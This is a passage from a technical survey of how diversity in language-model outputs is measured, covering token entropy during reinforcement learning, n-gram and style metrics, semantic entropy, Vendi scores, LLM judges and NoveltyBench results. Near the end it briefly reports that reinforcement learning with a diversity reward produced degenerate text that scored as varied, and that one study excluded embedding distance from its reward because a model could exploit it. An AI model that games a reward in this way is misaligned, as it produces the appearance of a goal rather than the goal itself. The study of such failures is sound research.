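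Token entropy does not always fall. Wang and colleagues trained with DAPO, a version of RLVR with looser limits on updates, and the entropy of the most uncertain tokens increased on their fixed set of answers. The top fifth of positions by entropy still overlapped 87 per cent with the base model's. Both the average entropy and the entropy at uncertain positions are therefore worth reporting. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines decision points as positions whose entropy exceeds a threshold. That threshold should come from the base model and stay fixed, because a top fifth recalculated for each checkpoint will always contain a fifth of the tokens.

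Entropy also varies by task. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that response entropy fell throughout RLHF but stayed notably higher for creative writing and role-play than for mathematics, code and logic. They also changed the mix of prompts during training, starting with code, then adding mathematics, then everything else. Under a schedule like this, average entropy on the training prompts would change even if the model did not, so entropy should be reported separately for each kind of task.

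### What moves the figure without a change in meaning

Longer answers and fixed formatting lower the average entropy per token, as the polite closing paragraph did for model A. Training settings can also change it.

One of these settings is clipping, which keeps the model close to the copy that generated the answers it is training on. GRPO, a widely used RLVR method, needs this because it usually updates the model several times on one batch of answers. It stops reinforcing a token in a right answer once the token's probability has risen by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, and stops penalising a token in a wrong answer once its probability has fallen by the same proportion. With a 20 per cent limit, a token that starts above about 83 per cent can never reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 100 per cent. The upper limit therefore mostly affects rarer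 tokens, and reinforcing those further would have raised entropy.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* by training models with random rewards, which carried no information about the answers. With both clipping limits at 20 per cent, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, because the upper limit lowered entropy more than the lower limit raised it.

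Clipping settings can also change what a model can do. With real rewards, Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit for a 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks hardly changed (38.0 to 38.2 per cent), but pass@32 rose from 53.5 to 58.5 per cent. Across 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model, entropy rose and fell with pass@32 but showed no clear relation to average accuracy. Higher entropy after a change in clipping might therefore reflect a real gain in variety, but we can't tell from entropy alone.

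Engineers can also keep entropy high. Cui and colleagues' method drops the updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that did this for about one token in 5,000 and kept entropy between roughly 0.73 and 0.64. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running Cui and colleagues' methods, reports that a related version kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary training did. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that version raised average accuracy only from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent.

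Another way is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for uncertainty. Jin and colleagues tested a version that adjusts the bonus to keep entropy above a set level. But *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that wrote coherent solutions before training with a strong bonus and largely meaningless strings of tokens afterwards. Its average token entropy had risen substantially, and nearly every position was uncertain.

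## Measuring variety of wording and style

Calculating token entropy requires a model's probabilities, which many companies do not publish. Measures of wording and style need only finished text, so researchers can also use them on commercial models and on human writing.

### Counting repeated word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. "Take the train" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) wanted to stop chatbots from answering everything with bland replies such as "I don't know". In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, they measured variety by dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the total number, so a score of 1 means that no n-gram repeats.

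Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) proposed self-BLEU in *Texygen*. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer against all the others and averages the results, so a higher score means less variety.

| | Three recommendations | One recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Take the train to Paris. Take the plane to Paris. Take the coach to Paris. | Take the train to Paris. Go to Paris by rail. Catch a Eurostar from London. |
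| Distinct words | 7 of 15 (0.47) | 13 of 15 (0.87) |
| Distinct word pairs | 8 of 12 (0.67) | 11 of 12 (0.92) |
| Self-BLEU (words and pairs) | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Each sentence on the left shares four of its five words and two of its four word pairs with the other sentences. BLEU is the geometric mean of these two fractions, √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. On the right, two sentences share only "to Paris" and the third shares nothing, so the average BLEU is 0.21. All three measures rate the right-hand set as more varied, although its sentences all make the same recommendation.

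The distinct ratio also falls as texts get longer, because each new word has more earlier words to repeat. Psychologists met this problem in the 1940s when they applied the ratio to children's speech, and found that the more a child said, the lower the score. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, corrected for it with a measure called expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD:

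EAD = U / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C])

U is the number of distinct tokens, C is the total number of tokens and V is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the number of distinct tokens expected from C draws if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 22,100 for fifty answers of 500 tokens and about 63,200 for fifty answers of 2,000 tokens, so the denominator is 2.9 times as large when the text is four times as long. For three five-word sentences, the correction changes almost nothing.

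Liu and colleagues compared both versions with crowd workers' ratings of ten dialogue systems. The correction raised the rank correlation with the ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. Ten systems are too few to be confident about differences of this size. On Twitter data, the corrected score still fell for longer texts.

The correction can also be too large. Karouzos and colleagues average EAD over sequences of one to five tokens, but use the size of the single-token vocabulary throughout. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible pairs, so random pairs would almost never repeat, but the formula treats them as if they repeated as often as single tokens. If 90 per cent of the 5-grams in the shorter set above are distinct, and 80 per cent in the longer one, the score for 5-grams rises from 1.02 to 1.27, although the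 longer set repeats itself more. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's variety of wording rose while its variety of meaning fell. If the later versions wrote longer answers, this error could explain part of the rise.

### Token entropy and wording during reinforcement learning

Jin and colleagues tested whether variety of wording follows token entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with GRPO on about 17,000 problems, and controlled entropy by running the training with four settings of the coefficient on an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, entropy collapsed. A coefficient of 0.001 softened the collapse, and 0.002 made entropy rise throughout the later stages of training. A coefficient of −0.001, which rewards certainty, made the collapse worse.

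They measured the variety of the model's answers to AIME 2024 problems at different points in each run. Their main score multiplies the distinct ratios for 1-grams to 5-grams. In the table above, this score is 0.31 for the three recommendations and 0.79 for the three ways of recommending the train. They also computed self-BLEU.

N-gram diversity and token entropy had an average Spearman correlation of 0.88 over the four runs. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if every checkpoint with higher entropy also has higher n-gram diversity. A shared trend could produce a high correlation, as with Cui and colleagues' curve. However, no correlation can exceed 1, so for four runs to average 0.88, each must have a correlation of at least about 0.52. That includes the run in which entropy climbed, so a shared downward trend is unlikely to explain the whole result.

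Answer length is harder to rule out as an explanation, because longer answers tend to lower both the average entropy per token and the n-gram score, which is not corrected for length.

Jin and colleagues conclude that entropy strongly correlates with "response diversity". They measured diversity by the overlap of wording in answers to 30 competition problems in mathematics, the subject the model was training on. Two solutions that use the same method in different words raise the diversity score, while two different methods written in similar notation lower it. The result is good evidence that token entropy tracks repetition of wording in mathematics, but it does not show whether the model was losing methods or cover stories, advice or characters.

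Their other results suggest that entropy's link to useful variety is weaker. Pass@64 should rise if a model tries more methods, but its correlation with entropy was only 0.13 on AIME 2024, where they also measured wording. That figure is noisy because, with 30 problems, pass@64 moves in steps of more than three percentage points. The correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.59 on the other mathematics benchmarks, and was negative for coding (−0.19) and for following instructions (−0.32).

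They also trained one model only on tokens from answers with average or better rewards and another only on tokens from answers with average or worse rewards. The first model's entropy ended at 0.015 and the second's at 0.88. The second model had a higher average pass@64 on mathematics (73.5 per cent against 67.7) but a lower one on coding and instructions (44.3 against 52.5).

### Long passages that many answers share

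A model can also repeat whole sentences with little effect on its n-gram score. Suppose it writes 100 answers of 300 tokens, and all of them contain the same 25-token sentence but otherwise share nothing. The sentence accounts for about 7 per cent of the 4-grams, so the distinct ratio for 4-grams falls only from 1 to about 0.93.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that Llama 2 models trained with RLHF often repeat long n-grams across answers to the same prompt. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from the base and RLHF models, using a top-p of 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the RLHF models to make overall n-gram diversity similar. The most common 10-gram for a prompt appeared in about 60 per cent of the RLHF answers on average, and a quarter of the answers shared a 25-gram. Almost twice as many RLHF answers as base answers shared at least one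 10-gram.

The matching was approximate. For the 70-billion-parameter models, 49 per cent of the base model's 4-grams were distinct, against 44 per cent for the RLHF model, so the base model still had a small advantage. With top-p set to 0.9 for both, the figures would have been 81 and 44 per cent.

Li and colleagues then aligned the 100 answers with software that biologists use for DNA and protein sequences. The RLHF answers shared passages that appeared in the same order, with more varied text in between, and overlapped most at the beginning and end. The base models' answers had no such shared structure. They suggest that the fixed passages serve as an outline, which makes the rest of a long answer easier for the model to predict.

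Later work identified shared phrases in many more models. Jiang and colleagues found word-for-word overlaps between answers from different models, and between answers to paraphrases of the same request. *Antislop* (2025) compared text from 67 models with human writing. The pattern "voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused three-word phrases in 69 per cent of the models, and "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words in all but one model.

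Models can share a few clichés and still write differently. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended prompts. On its scale, 1 means that answers from two different models are as similar as two answers from one model, and 0 means that they are as different as randomly paired answers. Overlap of wording, measured with BLEU, scored 0.34. Opening phrases scored 0.12 and closing phrases 0.10, so each model mostly had its own stock phrases. Similarity of meaning, measured with semantic embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), scored 0.91.

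Qiu and colleagues compared models released between 2024 and 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. A measure that pools several models' answers could therefore miss increasing repetition within each model.

Averages can also hide rare outputs. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found heavy reuse of a few stock words, opening phrases and rhymes, but also a long tail of varied poems. Fifty samples would mostly contain the stock phrases, which is enough to show what a user usually gets but not what the model can still write.

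### Style embeddings

A style embedding is a vector that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts written in a similar manner have similar vectors even if their subjects differ. Because people tend to write about the same subjects in the same way, a model that learns style by recognising authors can identify them by their favourite topics instead.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained their model on 210,000 sets of three Reddit posts. Two posts in each set had the same author, and the third was by someone else in the same conversation as one of them. Training moved the vectors of the two posts by the same author closer together and moved the third post's vector away. The posts by different authors were usually on the same topic because they shared a conversation, while only 27 per cent of the same-author pairs did. Matching by topic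 would therefore often give the wrong answer, which encourages the model to use style instead.

They tested the result by giving the model a sentence and two candidates, one with the same style but different content, and one with the same content but a different style. The original language model chose the style match 5 per cent of the time. After training, the best version chose it 42 per cent of the time, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so content still affects the vectors.

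In clusters of posts sorted by their vectors, the clearest patterns were missing full stops, a lower-case "i", line breaks and curly or straight apostrophes. Two very different people who punctuate the same way might therefore end up close together. *StyleDistance* (2024) trains on pairs of artificial sentences with nearly the same meaning but different styles, to reduce the influence of content.

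Readers also notice things that neither n-grams nor general-purpose embeddings capture well. Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in form. The ratings correlated most strongly with whether both answers used lists (0.59), and also with similarity in length (0.41). Their correlation with semantic embedding similarity was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Lists, headings and answer length are therefore worth measuring alongside any embedding score.

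### Comparing the style of people and models

*emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compares 826 student essays with 826 essays by language models on the same topics. It uses Wegmann and colleagues' model for style and a semantic embedding model for meaning. With each model, it averages the distance between every pair of essays in a set.

| | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
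| Mean distance in meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Mean distance in style | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Vendi score for style | 3.3 | 1.57 |

The human essays were about four times as far apart in style. Their Vendi score, an effective number of dissimilar texts, was also higher. The distances for meaning and style come from different embedding models, so 0.825 and 0.348 are not comparable.

The equal scores for meaning are weak evidence that models have as many ideas as people. Each set has one essay per topic, so most of the distance in meaning comes from differences between the topics. A model that always made the same argument about a given topic would get the same score. Testing whether models have fewer ideas than people would require many essays on each topic.

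The difference in style is more convincing, but part of it may come from who wrote the essays. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), which assembled them, took the human essays from three collections, including work by students at three British universities. Hundreds of students wrote the human essays, while only a handful of models wrote the others. One student who wrote all 826 essays might also have scored low. The collections may also differ in apostrophes and line breaks, which the style model detects. Without a base model, the comparison cannot show whether post-training caused the uniformity.

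*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how much style varies in model and human writing. The researchers had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue the openings of human short stories, and used StyleDistance vectors to measure how much style varied between the continuations. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's variance was about six times that of the human authors. It was 0.85 times the human level after supervised fine-tuning, and about half the human level after preference training and reinforcement learning.

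Some of the initial drop may come from the change of prompt, because the base model saw only the story while the others also received an instruction in a chat template. The base model may also have scored above people partly because it sometimes lost track of the story. Neither explains the later fall from 0.85 to about half, because the three post-trained versions received the same kind of prompt.

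They ran the same test on stories from a writing workshop and from a free publishing website. The human authors' styles differed clearly between *The New Yorker* and the other two sources. In the final version's continuations, the difference between sources was more than 90 per cent smaller, so the model continued a *New Yorker* story and an amateur one in nearly the same style.

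## Measuring variety of meaning

Measures of wording and style don't show whether a model has fewer ideas, because that depends on judging which answers mean the same thing. Some measures of meaning sort answers into groups, and others score how similar each pair of answers is.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of answers that mean the same thing, which is the H(M) term in the chain rule. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) gave an algorithm for estimating it in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the method further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The algorithm samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares.

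The sorting relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two statements mean the same thing if each entails the other. The software compares each answer with one member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. A separate language model labels each pair, in both directions, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It also receives the question, because "Paris" is not a statement on its own but is a complete answer to "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found the method 92.7 per cent accurate on trivia questions and 95.5 per cent accurate on questions about a passage of text.

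Suppose that seven of ten answers to the London to Paris question recommend the train, two the plane and one the coach. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats

and the effective number is 2.2. The model made three different recommendations, but it favoured the train so heavily that its variety is close to that of a model choosing evenly between two.

Kuhn and colleagues weighted answers by their probabilities instead of counting them. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three answers is 0.94 nats, but the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats because the first two answers mean the same thing and form one group.

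Counting answers works for models whose probabilities are not public, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as weighting them by probability. One reason may be that their weights use an answer's average log-probability per token, not its total. Two 20-token answers with total log-probabilities of −5 and −10 get weights of 0.78 and 0.61, although the first is about 150 times as likely. Adding up weights this similar is almost the same as counting.

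### When a low value means narrowing

Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right answer 79 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for an entropy that ignored meaning. Low semantic entropy on a factual question is therefore usually a good sign.

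*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) groups solutions to mathematics problems by their final answer and uses semantic entropy to measure difficulty, training the model on the low-entropy problems first. With this grouping, a model that always gets the right answer has a semantic entropy of zero, even if it uses three different methods. A fall in semantic entropy therefore shows narrowing only when many answers are acceptable, as with travel advice, or when the groups represent methods instead of final answers.

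Measured variety also depends on what counts as the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers said 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation.

Long answers make this problem worse, because two long answers almost never entail each other in full. If 50 stories each form their own group, the semantic entropy is ln 50, or 3.91 nats, whether the stories have 50 plots or one. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this for biographies by splitting each one into factual claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and measuring semantic entropy separately for each question. Stories need a different solution, such as grouping them by plot or setting, or training a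 classifier to recognise equivalent answers.

### Fewer next steps after reinforcement learning

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR reduces the variety of a model's mathematical reasoning. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 competition problems from several leading models and split the solutions into steps. A language model judge then merged steps that meant the same thing. This produced a tree for each problem, which branched wherever solutions took different routes.

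They chose 200 of these points and sampled 128 continuations at each from two versions of the same model. One version had been trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, and the other had the same training followed by RLVR. The judge grouped the continuations by meaning.

| Change after RLVR | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Number of groups observed | −2.3 | −8.0 |
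| Share of continuations in the largest group | +3.3 points | +7.0 points |

If the entropies are in nats, the effective number of next steps fell by about 16 per cent for Qwen and 35 per cent for Gemma. This drop comes from RLVR alone, because both versions had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

The judge's errors could account for some of the fall. Saha and colleagues found five mistakes in a sample of 100 judgements. If the judge sometimes treats two wordings of the same step as different steps, more varied wording will look like more varied ideas. RLVR might then appear to reduce variety of meaning when it has only reduced variety of wording.

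Another of their tests is less affected by this problem. They gave each model a partial solution and two fixed continuations, and measured how strongly it preferred one to the other. The continuations were either the same step in different words or two different steps. In all four model families, RLVR models had stronger preferences between different steps than models trained only by imitation. In three of the four, this gap was larger than the gap for different wordings of the same step.

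That test shows the direction of the change better than its size, because it compares average log-probabilities per token. If two 20-token continuations average −0.3 and −0.5, the test gives a 55 to 45 preference for the first, although the model is about 55 times as likely to write it.

Saha and colleagues also used mazes, where mistakes are easy to identify. At each step, the models chose left, right, up or down. Over 1,000 attempts per maze, the entropy of the squares that Qwen3-8B visited fell from 2.34 to 1.81 after RLVR. Some of this drop came from fewer errors. In a corridor, the only sensible move is to keep going, so a good model should have almost no uncertainty there. RLVR also lowered entropy in corridors, which is an improvement rather than a loss of variety.

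A further test blocked every move that would hit a wall, to see whether RLVR had also removed good routes. The model without RLVR then solved 62.6 per cent of mazes, up from 7.6 per cent, while the RLVR model solved 39.2 per cent, up from 13.0 per cent. The RLVR model made fewer mistakes on its own but did worse once neither model could make illegal moves, which suggests that it was exploring fewer of the valid routes.

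### Embedding diversity and the Vendi score

A model called an encoder computes a vector for each of a prompt's answers, and embedding diversity is the average distance between these vectors. This measure does not require deciding whether two answers are the same. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, and the similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 have an embedding diversity of 0.5.

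*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) turns similarities into an effective number of dissimilar answers. The method puts the similarities between n answers in an n × n table with 1s on the diagonal, divides every entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues. These measure how much of the sample lies along each independent direction of variation. They add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy.

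For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.56 nats and the Vendi score is 1.75. The score is 1 for identical answers and 2 for unrelated ones. When all similarities are 0 or 1, it equals the effective number from semantic entropy, so the ten travel answers again score 2.2.

When a model has many ideas, the Vendi score shows the loss of some of them more clearly than average distance does. If a model has eight unrelated and equally common ideas, two random answers are on average 0.875 apart. Losing half of the ideas reduces this to 0.75, a fall of 14 per cent, while the Vendi score halves from 8 to 4. The two measures can also disagree on real text. Su and colleagues found almost the same average distance in meaning for student essays and model essays, but the Vendi score was 89.0 for the students and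 83.8 for the models.

*Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) defines a family of scores with an adjustable order, q, where lower orders give rare answers more weight and the ordinary Vendi score has an order of 1. For the ten travel answers, the score is 2.6 at order 0.5 and 1.4 at infinite order, where it depends only on the most common recommendation. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order is more useful when training might remove rare ideas, but a small sample will often miss those ideas.

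### Scoring disagreement

An entailment classifier can measure disagreement between answers as well as group them. One score adds a point for each pair of answers that contradict each other, subtracts a point for each pair in which one answer entails the other, and ignores neutral pairs. "The train is the quickest way" contradicts "The plane is the quickest way", so that pair adds one point. "The train is the quickest way" and "The coach is cheap" are neutral, so that pair scores zero, although the answers give a traveller two different ideas.

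Contradiction scores therefore suit opinions and disputed advice better than stories, which rarely contradict each other. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured disagreement by having a language model rate sets of four answers from 1 to 5, with a separate rating for variety of content.

### How the number of answers limits the score

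Ten answers can form at most ten groups, so their semantic entropy can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and their Vendi score can't exceed 10. Even when the true value is within these limits, a small sample tends to give a value that is too low. If a model has ten equally likely ideas, ten answers will usually repeat some and miss others. The entropy from counting the groups then averages 1.77 nats, equivalent to 5.9 equally likely ideas. A model with two equally likely ideas scores about 1.9, so a fivefold difference between the models looks like a threefold one. With 50 answers each, the scores are about 9.1 and 2.0.

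*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that semantic entropy estimated from counts is too low at practical sample sizes, and proposes a more accurate estimator. This bias can make narrowing look smaller than it is, even with the same number of answers for every checkpoint.

The Vendi score also rises with the number of answers. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.8, ten answers score 2.4 and fifty score 3.5, although the average distance is 0.2 in both cases. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that the score settles with fewer than 10,000 samples if the similarities come from a limited number of features, but not if they come from a Gaussian kernel, a similarity function that has infinitely many features. An embedding often has around a thousand features, so a score based on 50 answers is probably still rising.

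### Choice of encoder and judge

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, tested how much the choice of encoder affects measured embedding diversity. They generated about 58,000 answers from 60 combinations of three models, four tasks and five sampling methods. Three encoders ranked the combinations by embedding diversity in largely the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.98.

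Language models acting as judges agreed much less. Five of them rated the diversity of 95 sets of ten answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and all five ratings were within a point of each other for only 39 per cent of the sets. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.39 for diversity, against 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty. Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest diversity ratings, on average 0.6 to 1.2 points above the other judges'. Switching judges between two checkpoints could therefore be mistaken for a change in the model.

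The judge's ratings and embedding diversity had a correlation of 0.67 across the 60 combinations. Each measure gave nearly the same ranking when Chen and colleagues recalculated it on random halves of the prompts, so noise doesn't explain why the correlation wasn't higher. The two seem to measure somewhat different things.

Chen and colleagues note that one of their encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2, reads only the first 384 tokens of a text. Su and colleagues used the same encoder to compare essays. Unless they split longer essays into parts, their scores for meaning reflect only the beginning of each one.

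Judges can be sensitive to the order of the options too. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. It chose the second set 87 per cent of the time, though the order was random. They instead asked for a separate rating of each set and averaged five attempts.

### Nonsense can score as diverse

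None of these measures shows whether the answers make sense. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write sets of four sentences about everyday situations, then made altered versions of them. In one version, three of the four sentences expressed the same idea. In another, the sentences were grammatical but made no sense.

| | Original sentences | Mostly paraphrases | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
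| Vendi score (maximum 4) | 2.01 | 1.55 | 2.63 |

Both measures correctly gave the paraphrases a lower score, but gave nonsense the highest score of all.

Slocum and colleagues found the same problem when they raised a model's temperature. Embedding distance and the judge's rating of disagreement kept rising as the text broke down. The judge's rating of content diversity eventually fell, so a judge may avoid this problem if asked the right question.

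Training a model to increase a diversity score can produce nonsense. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had copies of language models talk to each other for hundreds of rounds and measured the embedding distance between separate conversations. They tried 13 ways to make the conversations more varied. Only reinforcement learning with a reward for diversity increased the distance significantly, but the transcripts degenerated into repetitive, often nonsensical text. The distance was large because each conversation repeated something different.

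Higher temperatures had the opposite effect in their study. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of the model Phi-4 about 36-fold, but the distance between its conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. This may be because the encoder gives similar vectors to random jumbles of words but distinct vectors to different repeated phrases. Incoherent text can therefore raise or lower a diversity score.

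Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained models to write more varied stories but gave no diversity reward to stories below a minimum quality. They also left embedding distance out of the reward because a model could exploit it. Another option, if answers can be checked, is to measure variety only among the valid ones.

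### Agreement with human ratings

People don't always agree about diversity. Zhang and colleagues showed five trained annotators 70 pairs of sentence sets and asked which set in each pair was more diverse. The annotators' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, GPT-4o agreed with an annotator 80.6 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-4o's ratings to test 12 automatic measures on a larger set of sentences. Embedding measures, including the Vendi score, agreed with GPT-4o on 72 to 81 per cent of pairs of sets, while measures based on word sequences agreed on 48 to 74 per cent. This is good evidence that embeddings are better for measuring variety of meaning, but the test didn't compare the measures directly with people's ratings, and they could agree with those less often.

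Qiu and colleagues compared embedding similarity directly with human judgement. People rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning as well as form, and their ratings of meaning had a correlation of 0.42 with embedding similarity. The correlation rose to 0.61 when the same encoder matched individual sentences in the two answers, and even BLEU, which only compares wording, reached 0.54. Ninety pairs are too few to rank these measures with confidence, but a single vector may lose a lot of detail from a long answer. In one example, two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, while people gave them 3 out of 5 for meaning and 2 out of 5 overall.

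A judge can be right about which model is more varied overall and still be unreliable on individual prompts. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared a model trained for diversity with a baseline on 18 prompts. On average, people and the judge preferred the diversity-trained model by almost the same margin, with scores of 0.66 and 0.67. But the 18 pairs of scores the paper lists have a correlation of only about 0.41, although it describes the ratings as highly correlated.

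Judges do better with more specific questions. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had a judge sort stories into nine genres, three styles and three tones. It agreed with people 89.9 per cent of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (91.6 per cent). The entropy of these labels is easier to trust than a rating of overall diversity. But it covers only the attributes someone thought to include, so a model that told the same story in nine genres would get the highest possible score for genre.

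## Novelty benchmarks and the human comparison

Novelty benchmarks count the different answers a model gives to a fixed set of requests, and some compare that count with what people write in response to the same requests. A reader can't tell from an average embedding distance of 0.3 how many different answers to expect from a model.

### How NoveltyBench works

NoveltyBench, released in 2025, has 1,100 prompts. Its developers wrote 100 of them in four categories: randomness ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), factual knowledge ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing ("Tell me a riddle") and subjective advice ("What's the best car to get in 2023?"). GPT-4o selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT, picking prompts that allow several valid answers.

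A model answers each prompt ten times, and a classifier sorts the answers into groups, much as in semantic entropy. The test for sameness is looser than entailment, because two answers count as the same if a reader who had seen one would gain nothing from the other. Two recommendations of the same car therefore usually match, even if they give different reasons. The number of groups is the number of distinct answers.

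The developers built the classifier by labelling 1,000 pairs of answers by hand and training DeBERTa, a small language model that doesn't generate text, on them. They tested it on another 100 pairs. Given one matching and one non-matching pair, it rated the matching pair as more alike about 81 per cent of the time, which was better than word-overlap scores or fine-tuned OpenAI models.

Errors of this size can change the count considerably. Suppose a model gives one answer in ten different wordings, and the classifier wrongly separates two matching answers 20 per cent of the time. If it compares each new answer with one member of every group, it will find about two groups on average instead of one. The classifier can also merge answers that differ, which lowers the count.

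The count ignores quality, so NoveltyBench also has a utility score. It assumes a reader who looks at the first answer and then asks for another with probability p each time. A separate model rates the quality of each answer, and a repeated answer is worth nothing:

U = Σ p^(i−1) nᵢ qᵢ / Σ p^(i−1)

Here qᵢ is the quality of answer i, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. Suppose p is 0.8, quality is scored out of 10, and two models each answer the London to Paris question four times.

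| Answer | Chance that the reader sees it | Model that repeats | Model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | Train (quality 8) | Train (quality 8) |
| Second | 0.8 | Train (repeat, 0) | Plane (quality 8) |
| Third | 0.64 | Train (repeat, 0) | Coach (quality 7) |
| Fourth | 0.512 | Plane (quality 8) | Ferry (quality 6) |
| Utility | | 4.1 | 7.4 |

The repeating model scores (8 + 0.512 × 8) / 2.952 = 4.1, where 2.952 is the sum of the chances. The other model scores 7.4, although its answers are slightly worse on average. The order of answers also affects the score, and the repeating model would have scored 4.9 with the same four answers if it had recommended the plane second.

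### Results for 20 models

The NoveltyBench leaderboard has scores for 20 models, all from March 2025. These are some of them:

| Family | Model | Distinct answers in 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 6.66 | 4.63 |
| | 9B | 4.25 | 3.93 |
| | 27B | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3 | 1B | 7.74 | 2.81 |
| | 8B | 6.24 | 3.76 |
| | 70B | 3.49 | 2.87 |
| | 405B | 4.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Flash | 3.81 | 3.17 |
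| | Pro | 3.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 | Haiku | 2.94 | 2.50 |
| | Sonnet | 2.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | mini | 3.65 | 3.11 |
| | full size | 3.88 | 3.27 |

The published paper reports the same utility scores as the leaderboard, but its distinct counts are exactly one lower for every model. The differences between models are therefore the same in both, but the ratios change. On the leaderboard, the smallest Gemma has 1.7 times the distinct count of the largest Gemma, and in the paper it has 1.9 times.

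Larger models in a family often gave fewer distinct answers, most clearly in Gemma 2. GPT-4o and the largest Llama were exceptions, and the latter gave more than the 70-billion-parameter version. The smallest Llama gave the most of any model but had low utility, so many of its distinct answers were probably poor.

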